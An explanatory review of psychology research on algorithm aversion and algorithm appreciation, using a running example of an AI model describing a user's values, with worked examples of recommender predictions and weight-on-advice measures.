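# When People Accept or Reject Machine Judgments About Their Own Values and Interests

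## Machine judgments about a person and how acceptance is measured

A machine judgment about a person is a conclusion by software about what that person likes, values or would benefit from. Streaming services and online shops have made such judgments for years to predict which film or jacket a customer will want. Chatbots that keep notes on their users now make them too, often about more intimate things. Psychologists have asked since the 1950s why people resist judgments made by formula, and their later experiments have produced conflicting results. In some, people reject a machine that is more accurate than they are, while in others they follow advice more closely because they believe a machine produced it. Part of the conflict comes from grouping different kinds of judgment together, and part from measuring acceptance in different ways.

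### Prediction, description and recommendation

Take Ruth, who has chatted with an AI assistant for a year about her work, her family and whatever else was on her mind. She is about to accept a promotion. The assistant, which has all of these chats on file, tells her that she values time with her children more than the promotion.

That is a description, a claim about what matters to her. The assistant could instead have predicted, for instance, that she would take the job or that she would like it. Or it could have recommended that she turn the job down because staying put would serve her better.

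These judgments can easily differ. Ruth may well take the job because she needs the money, even though she cares more about her children, and then both the prediction and the description are right. The description also doesn't settle what she ought to do, since the higher salary might let her cut her hours in two years. Software blurs these differences. A video service predicts that a viewer will watch another episode and then shows it under the word "recommended", although nobody has asked whether watching it would do the viewer any good.

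### Preferences, values and interests

A prediction of what someone will choose is about a preference, a description like the one Ruth received is about a value, and a recommendation is supposed to be about an interest.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, define a preference as what a person chooses over something else and a value as what a person considers important. They follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. For example, wanting the aisle seat is a preference, while caring about independence is a value. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adds that preferences depend on how a person currently understands the options. If Ruth learns that the new job involves three weeks of travel a month, her preference may reverse even though her values stay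 the same.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference carries information about the values behind it and can be used to infer them. But Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points to a problem that computer scientists call degeneracy: for any observed behaviour, there is a large set of goals that would make that behaviour the best thing to do. For example, Ruth might leave the office at five every day because she wants to see her children, because she can't stand her manager, or because her childminder charges double after six.

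A person's interests are what is objectively best for them. Gabriel includes health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth, and gives several reasons why people's choices may not serve these interests. People may not know what a choice will lead to. They may be addicted, or give far too much weight to rewards that come soon. They may also have learned to want little because they never had much, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. One possible remedy is to ask what the person would want if they were rational and fully informed. This helps with ignorance, but a well-informed person can still want something harmful. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly notes that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values.

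(Gabriel also uses "values" in a moral sense, for what an agent ought to do. The experiments on acceptance mostly concern the psychological sense, what matters to a particular person.)

### How a recommender system predicts a preference

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will like and suggests them. One simple method compares people's ratings. Suppose Ruth and three other people have rated jokes from 1 to 5, and Ruth hasn't heard joke D yet.

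| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D | Distance from Ruth | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 1 | 4 | ? | | |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Elif | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1/4 |
| Carl | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1/11 |

The distance is the sum of the differences between a person's ratings and Ruth's on the three jokes that everyone has rated. Ben differs from her by one point on joke B and nowhere else, so his distance is 1. The weight is 1 divided by (1 + distance), which makes the people most like Ruth count most. The prediction for joke D is then the weighted average of the other three ratings:

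(5 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/11) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/11) ≈ 4.3

A plain average would have given 3.3. Commercial systems have far more users, more sophisticated measures of similarity, and clicks or viewing time instead of ratings, but many of them rely on the same assumption, that people who agreed before will agree again. *Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested recommender systems on jokes, comparing them with human recommenders at predicting which ones people would find funny.

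The calculation doesn't take into account what the jokes are about or why Ruth laughs. It produces an inferred preference, which is a conclusion about what she wants, but no account of her values.

### How a language model describes a person

A language model can infer something about a person from what they write and state it in a sentence. ChatGPT does this in everyday use through its memory feature. When a message seems to contain something useful for later, the model writes a short note, which it uses in future conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from 80 users who had requested their ChatGPT histories under European privacy law and donated them. It found that only 4% of the notes followed an explicit request to remember something, and classed the other 96% as started by ChatGPT. The count relied on trigger words such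 as "remember" and "save", so it would have missed requests in other wording. About half of the notes (52%) recorded something psychological, most often a wish, a preference or a goal. One recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions.

Dash and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, grade how well the user's history supported each note. It graded 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low grades are probably unfair, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. In one of the weak cases, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and the note reads "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but someone buying a present for a nephew could have typed the same request.

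Newer versions of ChatGPT's memory rely more on the whole chat history and less on single remarks. OpenAI's stated aims for the 2026 version include carrying context forward, respecting preferences and staying current. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, the system curates memories from past chats in the background and keeps a summary of each user, which the user can edit.

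Yun and colleagues built a multi-step procedure for inferring a person's values from chat logs. Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, mostly about their daily lives. Software then split each chat log into overlapping groups of four messages, and a model named the two most relevant topics in each group. Each topic was placed on a map near a part of life, such as work, people or leisure, and scored from −7 to +7 for how the person seemed to feel about it. Finally, a model used the chats to predict the person's answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which measures 19 values with three items each. The participants had also answered the questionnaire themselves. The procedure produces a value profile, with a score for every value, that a person can compare with their own.

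Ruth's assistant would have reached its judgment about her in a similar way, perhaps from forty messages about missed bedtimes and two about salary. This method is weak because people write to a chatbot about what troubles them, and a worry can fill a year of chats without being what they value most.

### Trust ratings, choices and weight on advice

Researchers separate stated acceptance, what people say about a machine's judgment, from behavioural acceptance, what people do with it. If Ruth replies, "You're right," but signs the contract the next morning, she has accepted the judgment in what she said but not in what she did.

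The simplest measure of stated acceptance is a trust rating. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants how much confidence they had in a statistical model's estimates, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The same question can be asked about any kind of judgment, including judgments about a person's values, but its drawback is that the answer has no consequences for the participant.

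Experimenters can make participants' pay depend on which source they choose. In one of the same experiments, participants forecast how well business students had done and decided whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their bonus. Each of ten forecasts earned a dollar if it fell within five percentiles of the truth. The bonus encourages participants to think, but someone who slightly favours the model gives the same response as someone who strongly favours it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) also point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people discount almost everyone's advice in favour of their own opinion, so a person who picks their own forecast over a machine's might have treated a human adviser no better. To isolate the effect of the machine, an experimenter has to give different people the same advice and vary only whether it is labelled as coming from a machine or a person.

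Weight on advice is a finer measure. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate. The measure is the share of the distance towards the advice that the participant has moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

With a first estimate of 100, advice of 140 and a final estimate of 120, the weight is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. Somebody who stays at 100 scores 0, and somebody who moves to 140 scores 1. A few people overshoot the advice, as with a final estimate of 150, which scores 1.25, or move away from it, as with 90, which scores −0.25. Logg and colleagues set scores above 1 to 1 and scores below 0 to 0. If the advice equals the first estimate, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

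When the adviser is another person picked at random, the most accurate policy is generally to average the two opinions, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Earlier studies that Logg and colleagues cite found that people move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. So a low weight on a machine's advice isn't by itself a sign of distrust in machines.

The average of this measure can hide differences in how people respond to advice. Five people who ignore the advice and five who adopt it have an average weight of 0.5, the same as ten people who meet it halfway. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice experiments, including those of Logg and colleagues, and found three peaks in the distribution of weights. Much of the variation came from whether people chose between their own opinion and the advice or blended the two. Advice can also affect people who give it a weight of zero.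 Schultze and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people who did not change their estimate could still become more confident, particularly when the advice was close to it, because they had used the advice as confirmation.

One person can therefore look trusting on one measure and distrustful on another. A man might give a forecasting program 5 out of 5 for trust but move his estimate only from 100 to 104 when it advises 140, which is a weight on advice of 0.1. Logg and colleagues note that people often stick with an intuition even when they recognise that another judgment is more likely to be correct. A woman might rate the program 2 out of 5 and say she would rather hear from a human expert, yet move from 100 to 130, a weight of 0.75, because she had little idea of the answer and the program's advice was the only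 advice available.

Algorithm aversion means choosing or trusting a human judgment over a machine's, even when the machine's is at least as good. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from a machine than from a person. Experimenters usually measure aversion through choices and ratings, and appreciation through how much weight people give to advice, so the same person could show both.

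For Ruth, an experimenter would have to make up a scale. Ruth might divide 100 points between the promotion and time with her children, giving 60 to the promotion and 40 to time with her children. The assistant's description gives that time 70. If Ruth gives it 50 after reading the description, her weight on advice is 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.33. Her signature on the contract is harder to score, because she may have rejected the description, or she may fully agree with it but need the money.

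### Why resistance first looked like a mistake

The psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. As Dietvorst and colleagues recount, it reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasts with formulas on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better. Many clinical psychologists didn't believe it. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, but Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe it as almost invariably equal or superior to human judgment.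 On those figures, clinicians and admissions officers who overrule the formula make more wrong decisions, which is why Dietvorst and colleagues call the aversion to algorithms costly. This argument depends on outcomes that somebody could look up afterwards, such as whether a parolee broke the terms of parole, and there is no such record of what Ruth values most.

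## The view that people abandon machines after seeing them make mistakes

For decades after Meehl's book, writers relied mostly on anecdote to explain why people resisted formulas. Some thought that people found formulas dehumanising, others that people doubted a formula could learn or wanted perfect forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues proposed and tested a different explanation, that people will often rely on a machine until they see it make a mistake, and then give up on it sooner than they would give up on a person who had made the same mistake. They suggest that a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid a jam and arrives twenty minutes late will probably think little of it, but may stop trusting a GPS that proposed the same detour.

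### The admissions experiment

In their Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an MBA admissions officer. They read eight facts about each real past applicant, including work experience, interview quality and the score on the GMAT, a business-school entrance test. They then predicted how successful the applicant had been, as a percentile among classmates. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer, and promotions and raises two years later. A statistical model made forecasts from the same eight facts. The instructions described it as sophisticated and based on hundreds of past students.

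The experimenters then varied whose results people saw. One group of 90 made 15 practice forecasts and learned the applicant's true percentile after each. Another 90 made no forecasts but saw 15 of the model's, each beside the true percentile. A third group of 90 made forecasts and saw each one with the model's forecast and the true percentile. The remaining 91 skipped the practice. Everyone then made the paid choice between their own forecasts and the model's for ten new applicants.

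The model forecast more accurately than people did. Its forecasts correlated with the real outcomes at .53, while people's own correlated at .16 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But the model still missed by an average of 22 percentiles on the paid forecasts, compared with 27 for the participants. At a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth, the model would have earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, and the participants $1.38. So anyone who watched the model through 15 rounds saw it make mistakes, usually large ones.

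People who had seen the machine's results were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own results had no comparable effect on their willingness to bet on themselves, even though their mistakes were larger than the machine's.

The confidence ratings, out of 5, follow the same pattern:

| Results seen in practice | Confidence in the model | Confidence in oneself |
|---|---|---|
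| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own only | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model's only | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Confidence in the model drops by about half a point in the two groups that saw it perform. People's confidence in themselves drops slightly after practice, but the change is small enough to be due to chance.

The drop partly reflected more realistic expectations. Before seeing any results, people guessed that the model would land within five percentiles 47% of the time. Those who saw only the model's results guessed 28%, which was closer to the true figure of about 18%, judging by the bonuses. People also overestimated their own accuracy: the group that saw both sets of results expected their own forecasts to land that close 32% of the time, but the true figure was about 14%. That group expected the model to do better, at 37%, yet most of them still bet on their own forecasts.

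### The other four samples

In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of results, and their bonuses followed one of three rules. Participants were reluctant to use the model under all three rules, but most reluctant when a forecast only had to come within 20 percentiles to earn money. This easier target raised their confidence in themselves but did not change their confidence in the model.

Studies 3a and 3b moved online, with 410 and 1,036 participants, and changed the task to ranking American states by how many airline passengers departed from them. The model's forecasts correlated with the true ranks at .92, compared with .69 for people's, and its average error was about half of theirs. Seeing it perform still made people less likely to choose it. Study 4 (354 participants) returned to forecasts about MBA applicants but had people choose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's.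 The effect appeared again, so pride in one's own judgment doesn't fully explain it, though people were more willing overall to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters at work, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better over the practice rounds. But as a group, the 741 were among the least likely to choose the model. In three of the four studies that allow the comparison, this held even among only those who had seen the model do better. In the fourth, Study 3a, the result did not reach statistical significance.

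"Abandon" is sometimes too strong a word. In Study 3b, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. In this subgroup, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. That is a real difference, but most of the people who had seen it perform still bet on it. Dietvorst and colleagues also acknowledge that many people in their studies refused a model they had never seen make a mistake, which their explanation doesn't cover.

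### Why a machine's mistake might count for more

Lower confidence in the model accounts for only part of the effect, because most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Dietvorst later suggested, as reported by his business school, Chicago Booth, that people treat human judgment as the default. When they consider replacing it, they ask whether the algorithm meets some target they have in mind, when they should ask whether it beats the human. In one experiment, participants who had heard that the algorithm usually fell short of their goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better.

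People can expect so much of a machine that it is bound to disappoint them. In Study 3b, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2.

The 2015 data don't support a different, older idea, that people prefer human forecasters because a human has a better chance of being perfect. In every condition where participants were asked, they thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast, even when few of them chose the model.

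Another explanation may be that people believe machines cannot learn. Participants rated the human as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reasoned that if people think an algorithm applies a simple fixed rule, they will take one error as evidence that the rule is bad and will stay bad. A person who errs may have been tired, or may do better next time. Lombrozo also doubted that "aversion" was the right word, since someone can prefer Thai food to Indian food without being averse to Indian food.

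Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested the idea about learning directly in *Watch Me Improve*. They asked 452 people online to imagine managing a call centre and to estimate how many calls would come in on a given day. The advice was labelled as coming from either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", but the numbers were identical. Some participants saw the advice only when making their final, paid estimate. Others first had eight practice rounds, in which they saw the adviser's estimates beside the true figures. For half of this second group the adviser's error stayed around 5.5%, while for the other half it started at 12% and shrank each round. Both versions were equally accurate by the eighth round, but the improving one was slightly less accurate across all eight.

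The average weight on advice at the final estimate was:

| Experience with the adviser | Industry expert | Prediction software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Eight rounds, no improvement | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Eight rounds, visible improvement | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Software lost almost half its influence when its errors stayed the same size, but kept most of it when it visibly improved. This fits Lombrozo's reading well. The most important comparison for the view is between software and an expert after the same record of no improvement (0.40 against 0.64), and that difference was only marginally significant. Berger and colleagues also left weights above 1 and below 0 unchanged, so a few extreme responses could have moved the averages.

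Another reason not to treat the 0.40 as an error is that the software was about as accurate as ordinary people, whose estimates in a pretest were also off by 5.5%. When two sources are equally good, the sensible weight is about 0.5, so the people who had seen the software err were closer to that than the people who gave it 0.75 at first. The call-centre participants were mostly giving up excess trust, whereas the 2015 participants lost money by turning away from a better forecaster.

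### How diminishing sensitivity favours the riskier forecaster

The remaining explanation has less to do with machines. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. According to Chicago Booth's account of the work, the difference between being off by 0 and off by 2 feels larger than that between being off by 10 and off by 12.

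In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) asked people to imagine predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and to rate how happy they would be with each result on a nine-point scale. Being off by one instead of exactly right lowered their happiness by 2.30 points, and each additional petal of error lowered it by at most 0.95. When they rated how somebody else would feel after betting on a die, being off by one lowered happiness by 5.25 points and larger errors lowered it almost no further, presumably because people think of a bet on a die as simply right or wrong.

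A penalty function turns this into arithmetic. If *e* is the size of the error, the penalty is *e* raised to a power α, and α between 0 and 1 produces diminishing sensitivity. Take α = 1/2, so that the penalty is the square root of the error. An error of 4 then has a penalty of 2, and an error of 9 a penalty of 3. Now compare a cautious model with an erratic person, over ten forecasts each, in an easy field and an uncertain one:

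| | Ten forecasts | Average error | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy field, model | 9 exact, 1 off by 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Easy field, person | 5 exact, 5 off by 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Uncertain field, model | all off by 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Uncertain field, person | 4 exact, 6 off by 9 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

In the easy field, the model has the smaller average error and is exactly right more often. In the uncertain field, the model still has the smaller average error but is never exactly right. Somebody who feels errors in this way would prefer the person there, because each of the person's six bad misses feels only a little worse than one of the model's modest misses, and the person is exactly right the other four times.

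In nine experiments with 4,820 people, Dietvorst and Bharti found that participants were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. According to Chicago Booth, people in some of these experiments chose their own forecasts more often as uncertainty rose, including people who recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They believed their own forecasts had a better chance of being perfect.

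This explanation doesn't require people to judge machines more harshly than humans, since the same preference would lead someone to turn down a cautious human forecaster. It also applies when people choose between machines. In one of Dietvorst's 2025 experiments, people picked one of three models to predict the next flower, and 61% chose the one that predicted the most common outcome. Only 13% chose the one that predicted the average, which minimises squared error, as designers commonly build models to do.

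Diminishing sensitivity doesn't fit the 2015 results well, though. Participants in the airline task thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, so people who cared mainly about being exactly right should have chosen it. Diminishing sensitivity probably explains why people resist machines in unpredictable fields such as investing or medicine better than it explains why watching a machine perform made them less willing to use it. Inflated expectations and the belief that a machine won't improve seem to me more likely causes of the second effect.

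### Replications, failures and recovery

Other studies support the basic finding. Logg and colleagues, who argue for the opposite tendency, list the 2015 paper and a 2002 study by Dzindolet and others among influential studies showing that people turn to human judgment after seeing an algorithm err. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Renier and others in which people lost trust in algorithms faster than in humans after an error, however serious the error was.

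The evidence from investing is more mixed. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants in a game lasting several days received advice from a human expert or an algorithm. Adoption started at 56% for the human and 58% for the algorithm. By day 7, the algorithm led by 16 points. The advice failed that day, and adoption fell back to 56% for the human and 54% for the algorithm. Adoption of the algorithm fell more, as the view predicts, but the drop erased a lead gained through good results and left the two about even.

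Longer experience can reverse the effect. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had people forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. According to the summary in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, with regular feedback and money at stake, people came to use the algorithm more often because they learned the limits of their own ability. The practice rounds in the 2015 admissions experiment were fewer and unpaid, which may be why people learned so little about their own ability in that study.

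Other ways to restore trust are less certain. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Apologies are less effective. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust in a robot on construction-style tasks before and after a scripted failure, and again after the robot apologised. People felt better about the interaction, but their belief in the robot's reliability only partly recovered. Among participants aged 18 to 24, the repaired trust also faded quickly.

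### Mistakes by language models

A statistical model in 2015 produced only a number, whereas a language model gives fluent arguments for its answer and can talk someone out of a correct one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still notice and react to a language model's mistakes. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the language model to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the condition, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the fifth measured how much it still influenced participants.

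When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time, and a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't see the correct answers, the good model persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%. Reliance usually started high and fell after evidence of mistakes, and a good record did little to raise it further. This is close to what Dietvorst and colleagues would expect.

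The comparison with human advisers is more mixed. In the fourth experiment, which gave feedback throughout, participants followed language models 83% of the time and other people 65%. But a half-right record, compared with a perfect one, counted against the language model more than against the human, which resembles the 2015 asymmetry. The effect was not large enough to make people prefer the human overall.

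People can also notice a model's mistakes without knowing the right answer if its explanation contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 308 people and found that they relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. Explanations without inconsistencies made them rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. But the reader has to notice the flaw. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning. People who flagged the error reported much lower trust, while those who missed it reported about as much trust as when the reasoning was sound.

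Outside the laboratory, many users say that mistakes haven't changed how much they trust language models. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how hallucinations, the false statements that these models present as fact, had affected their trust. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a significant one. Some of that last group had apparently not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. Several people said they adjusted their trust to the stakes, so a wrong drug dose would matter more than a wrong film date. The survey recorded what people said about their trust, and they may behave differently when they need an answer.

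### Forecasts without a true answer beside them

In the experiments that support this view most strongly, participants saw each forecast next to the true answer within moments, many times in a row. An admissions officer would wait years to learn how an applicant turned out. Berger and colleagues treat seeing the true answer as a precondition for the effect, and cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people kept relying on incorrect advice. The no-feedback results of Jones and colleagues also suggest that the effect depends on seeing the answer.

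The view's prediction for Ruth depends on what has happened during her year of chats. Suppose the assistant told her in March that she would love a weekend leadership course, and she left before lunch on the Saturday. Her sister had been just as wrong about a different course. The view predicts that Ruth will now discount the assistant's judgments more than her sister's, and even more if it keeps recommending similar courses, since that would suggest it hasn't learned from its mistake. We can only guess whether a bad tip about a course would also make her distrust the assistant's claims about her children, because participants in the 2015 experiments chose a forecaster for the same kind of forecast they had just watched it make.

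The claim that she values time with her children more than the promotion can't fail the way the course did, because nobody can show her the correct answer to compare it with. If she hasn't noticed any mistakes in the assistant's other judgments, this view gives her no particular reason to reject the one about the promotion.

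## The view that people give machine advice more weight than human advice

People who have not seen a machine make a mistake may trust it more than they trust another person. Logg and colleagues made this case in 2019 with six experiments and a follow-up. In most of them, everyone received the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Laypeople moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

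### The same number under two labels

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice that put it at 163 pounds, and guessed again. The actual weight was 164 pounds. An accurate final guess entered participants in a raffle for $10. One group read that 163 was the average estimate of participants in a past experiment. The other read that an algorithm had computed it from past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged many people's guesses.

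Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a person. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and responded like the average participant would have changed the guess to 152 pounds under the algorithm label and 149 under the human label.

Because the advice was identical, the difference has to come from what people assumed about its source. The same pattern appeared in later experiments:

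| Task | People | Human source on the label | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 275 participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| One stranger's attraction to another | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The same photograph, shown to students | 102 | Another participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
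| Follow-up, a visual estimate | 671 | One randomly chosen person | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The differences are consistent but modest. The effect sizes (d) that Logg and colleagues report for these comparisons lie between 0.33 and 0.44. Even when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, people moved at most halfway towards it, although an average of hundreds of guesses usually deserves far more weight than one person's guess.

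In the follow-up, participants learned that the human advice came from one person and the algorithm's advice from the estimates of 314 people. The most accurate policy was to give the person's advice a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's, but both weights were too low, by 0.66 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the person.

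*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) objects to designs of this kind because a human adviser picked for giving the same advice as a machine is not typical, which may distort what participants believe about where the advice came from. This objection is weaker here because the numbers really were averages of people's estimates. A bigger limitation may be what "algorithm" meant to participants. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define the word, the most common kind of answer (42%) was mathematical, such as a set of equations. Participants probably pictured a calculation, which is quite different from a chatbot that remembers their family.

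### Predicting whom a stranger would like

Logg and colleagues chose romantic attraction because they wanted the most subjective task they could think of. Participants read about a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, in descriptions that were identical except for the pronouns. They then saw a photograph of a possible date and predicted, on scales from 1 to 100, how attractive and how funny Julia or Mike would find this person and how much they would enjoy a dinner together. The advice for Julia's date was 54, 59 and 58, the averages from 48 earlier participants. Participants gave the advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, for both Julia and Mike.

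Specialists predicted the opposite result. Logg and colleagues showed the materials to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment and decision making, and offered them a better chance at a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than machine advice. People actually gave machine advice more weight, by nearly as much.

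So people don't automatically reject a machine's advice because the subject is romance. But the participants were predicting someone else's attraction, not their own. They knew nothing about Julia beyond a short description, and the reactions of 48 people are useful evidence about how a typical person would react. A participant deciding whether she found the man attractive would have had much better evidence, and an algorithm that disagreed with her would have looked wrong. The song task has the same limitation, because a chart position reflects what other people listen to.

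A Boston University summary of the work by Logg and colleagues suggests, as a question for future research, that this difference might explain why the literature is divided, since research on aversion had mostly examined decisions people make for themselves. The attraction task can't answer that question because none of its participants predicted their own feelings.

### Weaker appreciation against oneself and among experts

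Logg and colleagues also tested whether people prefer an algorithm's estimates to their own. They used the airline-passenger task from the 2015 experiments and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. Among those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves.

Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72), but people had more confidence in themselves (2.86) than in a fellow participant (2.53). That is why support for the algorithm was lower when the alternative was their own judgment. The instructions may also have raised the 88% figure, since they praised the model as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", while the human alternative was just another participant.

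The other limit is expertise. In a further experiment, 70 national security professionals from the United States and 301 online participants answered four questions, including whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants again gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, and when it was labelled as an algorithm's, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants.

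The professionals were reluctant to take advice in general, including from machines. The experiment can't show that expertise caused all of this reluctance, because the professionals differed from the online sample in other ways (67 of the 70 were men, for example). Ignoring the advice was also not always a mistake. On one question, about sanctions in response to a cyberattack, the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened.

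### How these results fit with those on mistakes

One difference is that Logg and colleagues never showed participants how the algorithm had performed. In the 2015 experiments, people who also hadn't seen any results either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent, so the two papers largely agree about people who haven't yet seen a machine err. Willingness to use the model fell after people had seen it perform. Berger and colleagues' call-centre experiment found both patterns with a single measure.

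The experiments also differ in what they compare the model with. In most of the 2015 experiments the alternative was the participant's own forecast, while the label experiments compare two outside advisers. The drop from 88% to 66% gives some idea of how much this difference matters. It can't fully explain the difference in results, because the 2015 effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecast.

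Whether people appear to accept or reject machine advice can also depend on the measure. A woman who gives machine advice a weight of 0.45 and human advice a weight of 0.30 shows algorithm appreciation. But both weights are below 0.5, so her own first estimate still counts for more than either adviser's. If she has to stake her bonus on one estimate, she may well choose her own, and an experimenter who offers only that choice will record her as rejecting the machine.

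An all-or-nothing choice doesn't by itself make people averse to algorithms. When Logg and colleagues let 52 students choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, 39 chose the algorithm. Timing therefore seems the most important of the three differences, because seeing a machine's mistakes can reverse the preference for it, while the comparison and the measure affect how strong that preference looks.

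Many real decisions also come without quick feedback. Logg and colleagues point out that someone who chooses one job candidate or partner never finds out how things would have gone with another.

### Pension advice from a language model

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied such a decision with advice from language models. Their participants were 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bore the investment risk of their own workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system, and could then revise their choices. A simulation of retirement wealth determined each participant's bonus, so both risk and return affected it.

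The researchers had generated two recommendations in spring 2024 from the same product information. One, from GPT-4 Turbo, was aggressive and put 30% of the money into a very-high-risk product. The other, from GPT-4o, was conservative and put only 5% there. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see one of the recommendations, with or without a short explanation.

With eleven products there is no single line from first estimate to advice, so the researchers used a version of weight on advice that measures movement in the recommended direction:

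weight on advice = (revision · recommended change) ÷ (recommended change · recommended change)

The dot means multiplying the two changes for each product and adding the results. Suppose a man starts with 50%, 50% and 0% of his money in three products, and the AI recommends 20%, 50% and 30%. The recommended change is (−30, 0, +30). If he ends with 30%, 60% and 10%, his revision is (−20, +10, +10), and his weight on advice is (600 + 0 + 300) ÷ (900 + 0 + 900) = 0.5. He moved half as far in the recommended direction as the AI advised, and also put more money into the second product, where the AI recommended no change.

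In the experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation. The average weight on advice was 0.51 among those who revised and 0.41 among all participants. The difference between the two randomly assigned groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between their recommendations. The explanations made no detectable difference.

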